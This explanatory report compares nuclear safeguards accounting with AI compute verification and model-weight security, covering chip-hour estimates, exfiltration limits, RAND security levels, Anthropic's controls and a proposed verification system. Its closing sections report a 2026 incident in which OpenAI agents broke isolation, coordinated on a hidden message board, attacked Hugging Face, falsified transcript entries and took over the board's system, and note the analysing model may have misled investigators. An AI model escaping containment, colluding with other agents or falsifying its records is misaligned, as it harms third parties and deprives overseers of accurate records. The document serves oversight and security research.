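Some of the equipment already exists. Ansari notes that data centres meter their electricity and that cloud companies record chip-hours to bill customers. But he found no published study of how often electricity readings would give a false alarm. The H100 has internal counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

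### Operations that a chip performs more than once

Engineers often have chips repeat calculations during training. A chip produces many intermediate results that it will need again later, and fetching a stored result from memory can take longer than recalculating it.

Suppose the declared training run needs 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations, and the chips repeat a third of them, for a total of 8.0 × 10²⁴. A verifier who estimates the total from electricity use will find 2.0 × 10²⁴ more operations than the model needed. As far as the verifier can tell, repetition may explain all of the excess, or the company may have stored the intermediate results and used the time for another model.

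Baker and colleagues propose limiting how many operations a company may repeat. Banning repetition entirely would remove the ambiguity but make training substantially less efficient. The problem is smaller when a company runs a finished model for its customers, because there is then normally no reason to repeat operations.

A company could also declare a program full of unnecessary operations. If the program performs the same calculation twice, the company could do it once, copy the answer and use the time saved for something else. A verifier that reran the program would get the same answer as the company, so it would also need to examine the code for unnecessary operations and check intermediate results as well as final ones. Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for such tricks among the problems researchers still have to solve.

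They also say that measuring chips from the outside suits agreements in which a fairly small undeclared share of computation would not be a major concern. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, even a small share may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How far the comparison with plutonium holds

Plutonium and advanced AI chips are both scarce, and few organisations have the equipment to make them, so governments can start accounting for them at a small number of places. Baker adds that plutonium is unusually easy to track because it gives off radiation. A single chip has no signal as distinctive, but a large group of chips uses a lot of electricity and releases heat that infrared cameras can detect.

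The scarcity may not last. Ansari argues that governments can build controls into chips only while a few companies dominate manufacturing, and that this period may end by the time the controls are ready. China also makes its own AI chips, which a register kept by American companies would not include.

The IAEA can use one significant quantity for plutonium because 8 kg is enough for a weapon whether a State keeps it for a month or a year. The number of hidden chips that matters depends on how long they stay hidden. At 40% utilisation, chips like those in the invented data centre would need to work together as follows to perform 10²⁵ FLOP:

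| Time before discovery | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,600 |
| 90 days | 3,200 |
| One year | 800 |

Inspectors who come once a year would therefore have to be able to detect a much smaller number of missing chips than inspectors who come every month. If chips were twice as fast, every number in the table would be halved. But owners replace their chips as better ones appear, so a chip that went missing ten years ago matters less each year. By contrast, a can of plutonium that went missing in 1965 is still a concern, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

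Computation is also easier to move than plutonium. A company can rent 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from each of three cloud providers and combine the results, and no single provider will see a job above the European threshold. Someone would have to merge the three providers' accounts to notice the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The customer can be in a different country from the chips. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Every chip could therefore be in its registered location even if a company that is not allowed to buy the chips is using them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts such rentals. The rule will take effect after 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese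 firms’ remote access*. Nvidia has also told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, but that could still leave nearly half their business with Chinese customers.

Any 8 kg of separated plutonium deserves attention, whereas most large computations are harmless. The same chips can forecast the weather or train a model that helps people attack computer networks, and the number of operations doesn't show which they are doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as electricity use and network traffic, though only where nobody was trying to deceive it. If 1% of the jobs in a data centre were training runs, and the software correctly classified 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs, about five out of six alarms would be false. Even a correct alarm would show only that someone was training a model,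 and the verifier would still have to test the model to learn whether it was dangerous.

Better software also lets developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in two years, and could then be trained without crossing the European threshold. If regulators lowered the threshold, they would have to supervise many more companies, and verifiers would have to find smaller amounts of missing computation. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system could prevent such training indefinitely, but they think verification could cover the most advanced models for a time, while governments and companies prepare defences against what those models can do.

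## Can model weights be accounted for when they can be copied?

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are hard to account for because a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place. Inspectors can discover that a can of plutonium or a chip is missing by counting, but a count of files would not show them that a company had lost control of its most valuable model.

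### An inventory that balances after a theft

Suppose an AI company has authorised 12 copies of a model. At the next inventory, staff find all 12 and confirm that nobody has changed them. The book and physical inventories are both 12, so the MUF is zero. The MUF would still be zero if someone had copied the weights a week earlier and taken the copy away.

Nuclear material accountants subtract whatever leaves an area from what should remain there. This balance equation works for plutonium because the same gram can't be in two places, but it doesn't work for model weights because a copy can leave the area while the original stays. Better instruments would not help, because counting files involves no measurement error.

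An unauthorised copy affects the balance while it is still on the company's own computers. If staff find 13 copies and the books list 12, the MUF is −1, so the sign of trouble is an apparent gain rather than a loss. To find the extra copy, staff have to search for unlisted files as well as check the listed ones. The search will not find the copy once it has left the company's network.

Deletions are also hard to confirm. If staff recorded erasing a copy when they retired a server, nobody can tell from the 12 remaining files whether they did erase it, or whether someone had copied it first. For the same reason, recovering stolen weights is less reassuring than recovering stolen uranium. Smirnov no longer had his uranium after Russian police seized it, but police who seize a laptop with stolen weights on it can't tell how many other copies exist.

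### What a company can still record

A company can identify each version of its weights with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the whole file. If anyone changes even one number in the file, the hash will almost certainly be different, so staff can use it to confirm that a copy is the authorised version, unaltered. But a matching hash doesn't show whether anyone has copied the weights, because reading a file doesn't change its hash and a stolen copy has the same hash as the original.

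The company can also record who opened the files, who approved the access, and how much data left the system. In nuclear terms, most of these records are a form of control, because they concern who may handle the weights and whether the weights have changed.

| Record | Nuclear equivalent | Type | After someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised copies and their locations | Itemised inventory | Accounting | Still balances, unless staff find the extra copy |
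| Hash of each copy | Seal check | Control | Still matches |
| Hash of the software that protects the weights | Check for tampering with equipment | Control | Differs if the thief altered the software |
| Each access and its approver | Vault log and approval | Control | May identify the account that the thief used |
| Volume of outgoing data | Flow measured at the boundary | Accounting, or control if a system blocks the excess | May reveal an unexplained excess |

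Only the first and last records include a quantity that staff can compare with an expected figure. The inventory of copies is exact, but a theft can leave it unchanged. Measuring the volume of outgoing data is a better way to detect theft, because a thief who copies the weights over a network adds to that volume.

### Approving copies and logging access

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to propose five security levels for protecting weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable States.

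At level 2, the company keeps weights only on servers, not on laptops. Researchers may still have made unlisted copies, so the company either prevents copies that break its rules or searches its network for them. At level 3, the company keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy. A register of copies is therefore unlikely to be complete below level 3.

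RAND also suggests limits on how many people have each kind of access at level 3:

- 20 people may make full copies.
- 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.
- 100 may run their own programs on the weights through a system that limits the output.

The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the company sharply cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

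Logging becomes stricter with each level too. At level 1, the company records which account accessed the weights and when. At level 2, it stores the records in a system that lets people add entries but not edit them, much like the tamper-proof log that the IAEA recommends for nuclear accounts. At level 3, staff also review a sample of interactions, and software looks for unusual activity. Level 4 adds hardware protection for the logs.

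A log is most useful when the company already suspects something. If an authorised researcher misuses an approved session, the entry may look like any other, and if an intruder has taken over an employee's account, the log will show the wrong person. The two-person rule makes both harder, but only if the second person understands what the first is doing. Colleagues may also notice what the software misses. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

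### Outgoing data as a flow

Suppose the invented company's model has 10¹² parameters, each stored in one byte, so the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A service that sends out 1 GB a day would need 1,000 days to send that much data, while one that sends out 200 GB a day would need 5. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that data centres running AI models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day, so 200 GB is the more realistic figure.

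Those times assume that all the outgoing data is stolen, and customers would notice that. If normal traffic varies by 5% from day to day and staff don't investigate increases smaller than that, the first service could lose 50 MB a day without anyone noticing, and the second could lose 10 GB.

| What leaves unnoticed | Service sending 1 GB a day | Service sending 200 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| All outgoing data | 1,000 days | 5 days |
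| An excess of 5% | 20,000 days | 100 days |
| An excess of 5%, if a tenth of the data is enough | 2,000 days | 10 days |

The check becomes weaker as the flow grows, because normal variation grows with the flow but the amount that matters stays the same. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem.

The last row reflects RAND's warning that a compressed version of the weights may work nearly as well as the original, and that part of a model may be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. This is a rough safety margin. Nobody has established a "significant quantity" for weights, which would differ between models and could shrink as compression improves.

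The company can also use the measurement as a control by blocking output above a fixed limit. For researchers who run their own programs on the weights, RAND suggests keeping total output per year below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a year, so copying out all the weights would take 100 years.

RAND's other examples are less strict. It suggests that each approved researcher could have 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One account would take more than 80 years to send out 1 terabyte of weights, but 50 accounts could send out 600 GB a year. That is 60% of the weights, far above RAND's own example of 1%. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who controlled several accounts would not need their cooperation. The company therefore has to limit total output as well as each researcher's output.

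The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. Judging by the invented figures, both sides could be right about different systems. A limit of 10 GB a year may suit a few researchers, but a service with 200 GB of daily traffic would reach it in a little over an hour.

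### Checking whether the replies are genuine

Measuring volume can also miss stolen data hidden inside ordinary replies, because the hidden data need not increase the total. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the replies themselves. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, but a computer can reproduce those choices if it has the same model, request and random numbers. A separate, trusted server can therefore repeat some of the work and compare the results.

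The comparison is never perfect, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change a reply even when nobody has interfered. The checker has to tolerate these differences, and a thief could hide a little information within them. In their best-known example, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the outgoing data could carry stolen information. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through about 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

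The same percentage would reduce the invented service's possible leakage from 200 GB a day to 1 GB, the most an unchecked service could leak if it sent only 1 GB a day. At that rate, a thief would need 1,000 days to take all the weights, or 100 days if a tenth of them is enough.

The 200-day figure is an extrapolation from tests that Rinberg and colleagues ran on openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the model in their example. The method also requires the checking server to be secure, and it would not catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

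Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen gradually over months or years may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. A thief who collects plutonium slowly doesn't face this problem.

A company that tests every reply also risks repeated false alarms, like an accountant who closes a plutonium balance every week. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that staff can check after every reply, for as long as they like, with the chance of ever getting a false alarm kept below a level set in advance. In trials on four models, the test failed to detect some very slow leaks within 250 replies. Leaks that slow may be of little use for stealing a whole model, but they could still reveal a small secret such as a password. The paper concludes that such checks can limit leaks through replies but can't rule them out, because a service has to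 send replies.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has described its controls in some detail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI developers, calls Anthropic's safety framework comparatively detailed and credits it with committing to outside audits.

In May 2025 the company introduced stricter protection for the weights of a new model, Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the measures included:

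- **Access.** An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and obtain a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
- **Logging.** The company collects security records centrally, analyses them automatically and monitors access to the weights.
- **Outgoing data.** It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and can block suspicious traffic.
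- **Changes.** Developers must cryptographically sign changes to important code, and some changes need extra review.
- **Partners.** Other companies that host the models must keep audit logs and control who approves their deployment.

Almost all of these are controls. Anthropic also lists restrictions on where it stores data, but does not describe an inventory of copies. Anthropic's shorter statement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, singles out the limit on outgoing data as the measure most specific to weights, because the limit relies on their large size. The company called this limit "preliminary" and published no figure for it, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. It expected the limit would eventually be low enough to make removing the weights before someone noticed very difficult.

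The protections also have a large exception, because Anthropic's standard covers only "basic" insiders, whom it defines as people without access to the systems that process weights. People who have such access, or can request it for a limited time, are classed as "sophisticated" insiders and fall outside the standard's scope. They still need a second person's approval, but the company does not claim to be highly protected against them. Nuclear accounting and control, by contrast, concentrates on the employee whose job is to handle the material.

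*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes that Anthropic meets even this standard, which is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Part of the essay's argument is about which insiders the standard covers. In 2025 the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The Future of Life Institute has since urged the company to reverse its retreat from pause commitments in version 3.0 of the policy. A failed control has fewer consequences if a company no longer has to pause when its security falls short.

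### Progress since RAND's proposal

In 2024 RAND said that no company could yet achieve level 5, which would require keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when a model is in use for customers. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, that is working on a standard and a technical plan for reaching level 5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. The standard's publication doesn't mean that any company has built what the standard describes.

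The evidence on current practice is limited. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, which would break a level 2 rule, though the speaker expected this to become less common. The two accounts could both be true if companies have advanced controls around their main systems but a few forgotten copies elsewhere, in which case the weights would be only as secure as those copies.

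Companies have commercial reasons to protect their models, but these may not be strong enough. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its AI systems, and that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. The US Atomic Energy Commission relied on similar commercial incentives before the shortage at Apollo.

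### Known leaks

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports of a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and of a leak that the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Neither company lost its own copy, so an inventory of authorised files would have balanced in both cases. The leaks became known because the weights appeared in public.

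In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face. The company reported access to internal data sets and credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. The article does not mention stolen weights, so the breach is not a documented third case.

Two public cases are a poor guide to how often models are stolen, because a thief who wants to use a model privately has no reason to publish it, and copying leaves the owner with nothing missing. Nuclear thefts can also go unnoticed, but someone could in principle find the loss by weighing the remaining material.

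### Distillation and published weights

A critic could argue that guarding the files is pointless because competitors can copy a model's abilities without them. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's replies. The requests may all come from paying customers, so neither the access logs nor the inventory will show anything wrong.

After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, two senior American officials described distillation as "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. But Transformer notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports a claim that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which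 could make distillation cheaper.

Someone who successfully distills a model must still train a new one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that expense and need only the computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief could also run it without the owner's monitoring and safeguards.

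The objection is much stronger for published weights. Once anyone can download a model, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. A hash can still help users confirm they have the genuine version, but a register of copies would serve no purpose. Before publication, the company may still be testing whether the model is safe to release, and a leak would prevent it from making that decision.

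Records of files also don't cover what employees know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's expertise, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. Even if a company kept perfect records of its weights, others could still learn how it created them.

Accounts are most useful for a model that the company has not released. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so stealing the weights is worth more to them. The company also isn't sending replies to customers, so if staff keep the model's output inside the secure system, outgoing traffic can stay close to 1 GB a day instead of 200. An unexplained 10 GB transfer would then be ten times the normal daily total, but it would be within the normal variation once the service opens to the public.

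## Could one AI record serve both internal security and outside verification?

AI companies log who uses their computers, what programs they run and how much data leaves. Security staff use these logs to look for theft, and an outside verifier could use them to check the company's claims about its work. Suppose an AI company has a data centre with 10,000 chips, and one night an employee's account starts a job on 2,000 of them. According to the log, the job loaded a particular version of a model, ran for nine days and sent 40 GB of data to storage outside the building.

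The company's security staff want to know whether the employee had permission and whether the 40 GB contained model weights. A national regulator wants to know whether the job was a training run the company should have reported. International inspectors want to know whether the entry is genuine and whether the other 8,000 chips were doing unrecorded work.

| | Company security | National regulator | International verifier |
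|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | An employee, an intruder or an AI agent | The company | The State, perhaps with its companies |
| Detail | Every access and transfer, with the account used | Training runs, safety tests and serious incidents | Evidence that declared work explains the chips' activity and follows the rules |
| Speed | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks | Before a hidden model is ready to use |
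| Secrecy | Most staff can't read the record | Officials read it in confidence | Secrets stay in the building and only findings leave |
| Independence | Suspects can't edit the record | Officials choose what to see | Inspectors choose samples and control their own instruments |

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, so the company has to consider that its own product might tamper with its records. Nuclear accountants don't have this problem. Otherwise the conflict is the same as at the MOX plant, where the organisation that protects the accounts from thieves is itself under suspicion when an outsider checks them.

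### The case for sharing

Only the company can record everything its chips do, and a second complete set of recording equipment would be expensive. The company also has a reason to keep the record accurate. If managers deleted every trace of a secret training run, their security staff would have a blind spot that an intruder could use.

That incentive works only if the verifier sees the same record that security staff use. Otherwise managers could keep a full log for themselves and show the verifier a shorter one.

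Some of the equipment would serve both purposes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, predicts significant overlap between the hardware needed for verification and the hardware needed to secure advanced models. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* gives attestation as an example: a chip proves to someone else that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, can prove which code is running in a protected part of the chip. A company could use these checks to find a counterfeit chip in its own racks, and an inspector could use them to test a declaration.

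According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report on verification, many tools for checking States could also help domestic regulators. It adds that some would be excessive for that purpose, because companies tend to be less adversarial than States and less willing to break the law.

### The case against

In outside verification, the organization being checked writes the AI record itself. One of its managers can change a line in the file without leaving a trace, and nobody can measure the computation again afterwards to check the record.

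Sharing the record also helps attackers. A full log would show a thief where the weights are, which accounts can open them and when the security staff respond. If the regulator keeps a copy, a thief could steal it from there instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and warns that even the location or capacity of a data centre could reveal strategically sensitive information. A training log would also interest competitors, because it contains clues to how the company built its model.

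*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that monitoring built into chips should collect only limited information, such as snapshots of the weights or whether a training run passed a threshold. A thief would gain little from learning that a run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but a snapshot would contain the weights the company is trying to protect.

Bernabei and colleagues also expect companies to worry about what else a government might do with the access. They cite the 2016 dispute in which the FBI insisted that Apple help it get into a suspect's iPhone. The FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before a court could rule, so the legal question stayed open. An AI company might similarly fear that officials would use a record meant for checking training runs to investigate its customers.

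*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses how States could verify several kinds of agreement under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the team works, describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one party that another is following the rules while keeping the most important secrets of both secure. A shared log in plain text does not meet this ideal, so designers have looked for ways to share evidence about a log without sharing its contents.

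### Committing to a record in advance

Suppose the company calculates a hash of its log every hour and sends only the hash to the verifier. The hash reveals nothing useful about the entries. If the verifier asks six months later for a particular hour's log, the company has to produce a file with the same hash, which it can't do if anyone has changed an entry since.

This also helps the company's security staff. An intruder who takes over the logging system can delete the evidence of a break-in, but not a hash the company has already sent elsewhere.

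The hash reveals only changes made after it was computed. If someone enters a false line at 14:05 and the company hashes the log at 15:00, the log will still match its hash. A job that nobody logged won't produce a mismatch either. The verifier therefore needs some evidence that the log was true and complete when the company hashed it.

### Cankaya's design for two sides that distrust each other

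Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes capturing the data that goes in and out of the chips instead of relying on the owner's description of what the chips are doing. The proposal is meant for an agreement between rival States. It assumes that the owner may be a government cheating together with all its companies, and that the verifier may be a government trying to steal their secrets.

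The system would work in five steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips, and hash it without interpreting the contents.
2. The hashes go to the verifier and the owner. The owner keeps the traffic and recalculates the hashes, to make sure that the taps are sending out nothing else.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The owner takes the matching traffic into a sealed audit room inside its own data centre.
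4. At least three computers in the room repeat the work and check whether it followed the rules. The owner trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

The owner fails the check if it can't produce traffic that matches a hash. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

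The design relies on parts that both sides can inspect, such as a splitter that divides the light in an optical fibre between two strands of glass, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. The audit room also has nuclear precedents, such as instruments engineers have built that analyse the radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed the test.

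Cankaya designed the system for verification, but companies already capture network traffic for their own security, so one capture could serve both purposes. Security staff could immediately search the traffic for stolen weights, while the verifier would hold the hashes and see only verdicts on a few samples.

The company would still need its internal logs, because the taps miss anything an employee does without sending data across the boundary. The stored traffic would also contain customers' requests and the model's replies, so the company would have another valuable set of files to protect.

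### What random re-running can rule out

The audit room can repeat only a small part of the data centre's work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, checking 300 gives the verifier a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Larger data centres don't require more checks.

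The same percentage of hidden computation is a larger amount in a larger data centre. At 40% of their maximum speed, 100,000 chips like those in the invented data centre would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Hiding 1% of that would be enough to train a model above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while 0.1% would be about an eighth of the threshold. If each record covers the same amount of computation, 300 checks a year would be too few for this data centre and 3,000 would be about right.

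The calculation assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. This requires the audit computers to reproduce the original result exactly, but chips round numbers differently depending on how they divide up the work. Cankaya argues that the owner can solve this by recording a few settings, of which only one, the number of requests processed together, changes while a model is serving customers. He has reproduced results exactly on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

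Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit room. These cryptographic proofs let the owner show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, one chip would need just under three days for 300 proofs. But these proofs don't yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, so they can't confirm an exact match.

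Even a reliable system would raise false alarms, because a stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Cankaya expects millions of checks a day. If faults caused one in a million checks to fail when no one had cheated, two million checks a day would produce about two false alarms. The two sides would need to agree on how to tell a fault from a violation, or a cheat could blame every mismatch on the equipment.

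### Evidence from outside the log

Accounting for compute with independent sensors can show that a log is incomplete. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power and network monitors that could be added to existing data centres and report any tampering. These monitors could not show what the chips were calculating, so the verifier would still need the log.

Baker and colleagues include such sensors in a six-layer scheme. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. An engineer who worked on an undeclared model could tell the verifier which part of the log is false, even if every hash matches.

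The layers that depend on people need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance fairly soon. It is uncertain how well these layers would work, because a government may involve only a few loyal people in a violation. The technical layers could eventually give more precise evidence, but a determined State could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

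### A national authority between the company and the inspectors

In nuclear safeguards, the plant reports to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar possibility for AI, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before providing them.

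A national authority could read sensitive records under domestic secrecy laws, send a summary abroad, and warn a company if its records suggest a theft. The government would have independent evidence against a company that lies, since the chip provider has its own records of the job. An international verifier gains much less if the government, the developer and the chip provider are cheating together. The verifier would then need direct access to samples, as the IAEA does.

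Who should carry out inspections may depend on how many countries take part. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. In two-party treaties, the countries inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more parties used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate.

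One proposal for AI is a new international organisation that would continuously monitor data such as electricity use and chip exports, and visit a site when something looked wrong. Recruiting inspectors could be difficult. IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### What engineers have built so far

| Part of Cankaya's system | State of development |
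|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
| Fast hashing in simple hardware | Researchers have designs, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
| Removal of hidden signals from network traffic | Researchers have built a version on a programmable switch, but not in fixed hardware |
| Exact re-running | A proof of concept on a small model |
| The complete system | A design on paper |

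Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He lists basic questions that are still open, including how to install the taps securely and how to power the audit room without leaking information through the power line.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware for verification between States is feasible. The most optimistic expert estimate was that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it is impossible.

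Even a perfect AI record would miss a secret data centre, as a chip register would. A reader raised this in the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, and the respondent agreed but treated it as a separate, largely political problem.

### The July 2026 breach as a test of company records

Outsiders rarely examine an AI company's internal records, but they did after the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

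On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published the results of a joint investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their three investigators had spent six days working at OpenAI and did not check OpenAI's account.

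They mainly used a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems or run the model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts for the investigators. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a larger set of 1,196 that partly overlapped with the first. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could check one record against the other because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, like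 a shipper's and a receiver's figures for one drum of uranium, although both records came from OpenAI.

| Weakness in the records | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|
| Transcripts had no times for individual actions | The exact order of events, which investigators had to reconstruct |
| Computer resets had erased parts of many transcripts | What some agents did during the gaps |
| Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts | Whether they had also made falsifications that were harder to spot |
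| Agents had gained control of the system holding the board before OpenAI copied it | Whether they had changed or deleted messages |
| OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July | What the agents did in OpenAI's own systems afterwards |

In the falsified entries, the transcript listed one command while the computer ran another. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the message board, but could not rule it out.

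Hashes would have helped with only one of these problems. If OpenAI had sent an outsider an hourly hash of the message board from 8 July, investigators could have confirmed that nobody had altered the messages later. Hashes would not have exposed the false commands, because those were already false when they entered the transcript. To catch them, OpenAI would have needed a second recording that the agents could not reach.

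The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Independent access to records is less useful if the verifier depends on the suspect's tools to understand them.

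OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. But the investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their editing decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American accident investigators have.

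The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in future investigations METR wants to run the models involved, search their training data, see complete transcripts and interview staff. At OpenAI, the investigators got much of the transcript and interview access they wanted, but they could not run the main model or study how its behaviour arose in training.

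### How long detection and reporting took

The first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began early on 11 July. Someone reading the messages as they appeared would have had more than two days to stop the agents. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May. Outside investigators could still learn a lot from the messages in August, but by then it was too late for the company's security staff to use them to prevent the attack.

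Another case from 2026 involved a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. The access happened in June and was discovered in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September. Discovery therefore took one to three months, and the government found out ten days to six weeks after that.

Better logs and faster reviews could shorten the time to discovery, but not the delay between discovery and telling the government. To shorten that delay, the government would need either a strict reporting deadline or its own access to the record.

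### What laws and agreements require

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the White House accord of September 2026 requires one record for both purposes.

The AI Act comes closer, because it requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. But the Act doesn't require the developer's security log and the Commission's evidence to come from the same source, nor does it require the developer to commit to its logs in advance.

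According to Bernabei and colleagues, President Biden's executive order required developers to tell the US government about plans for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. That duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

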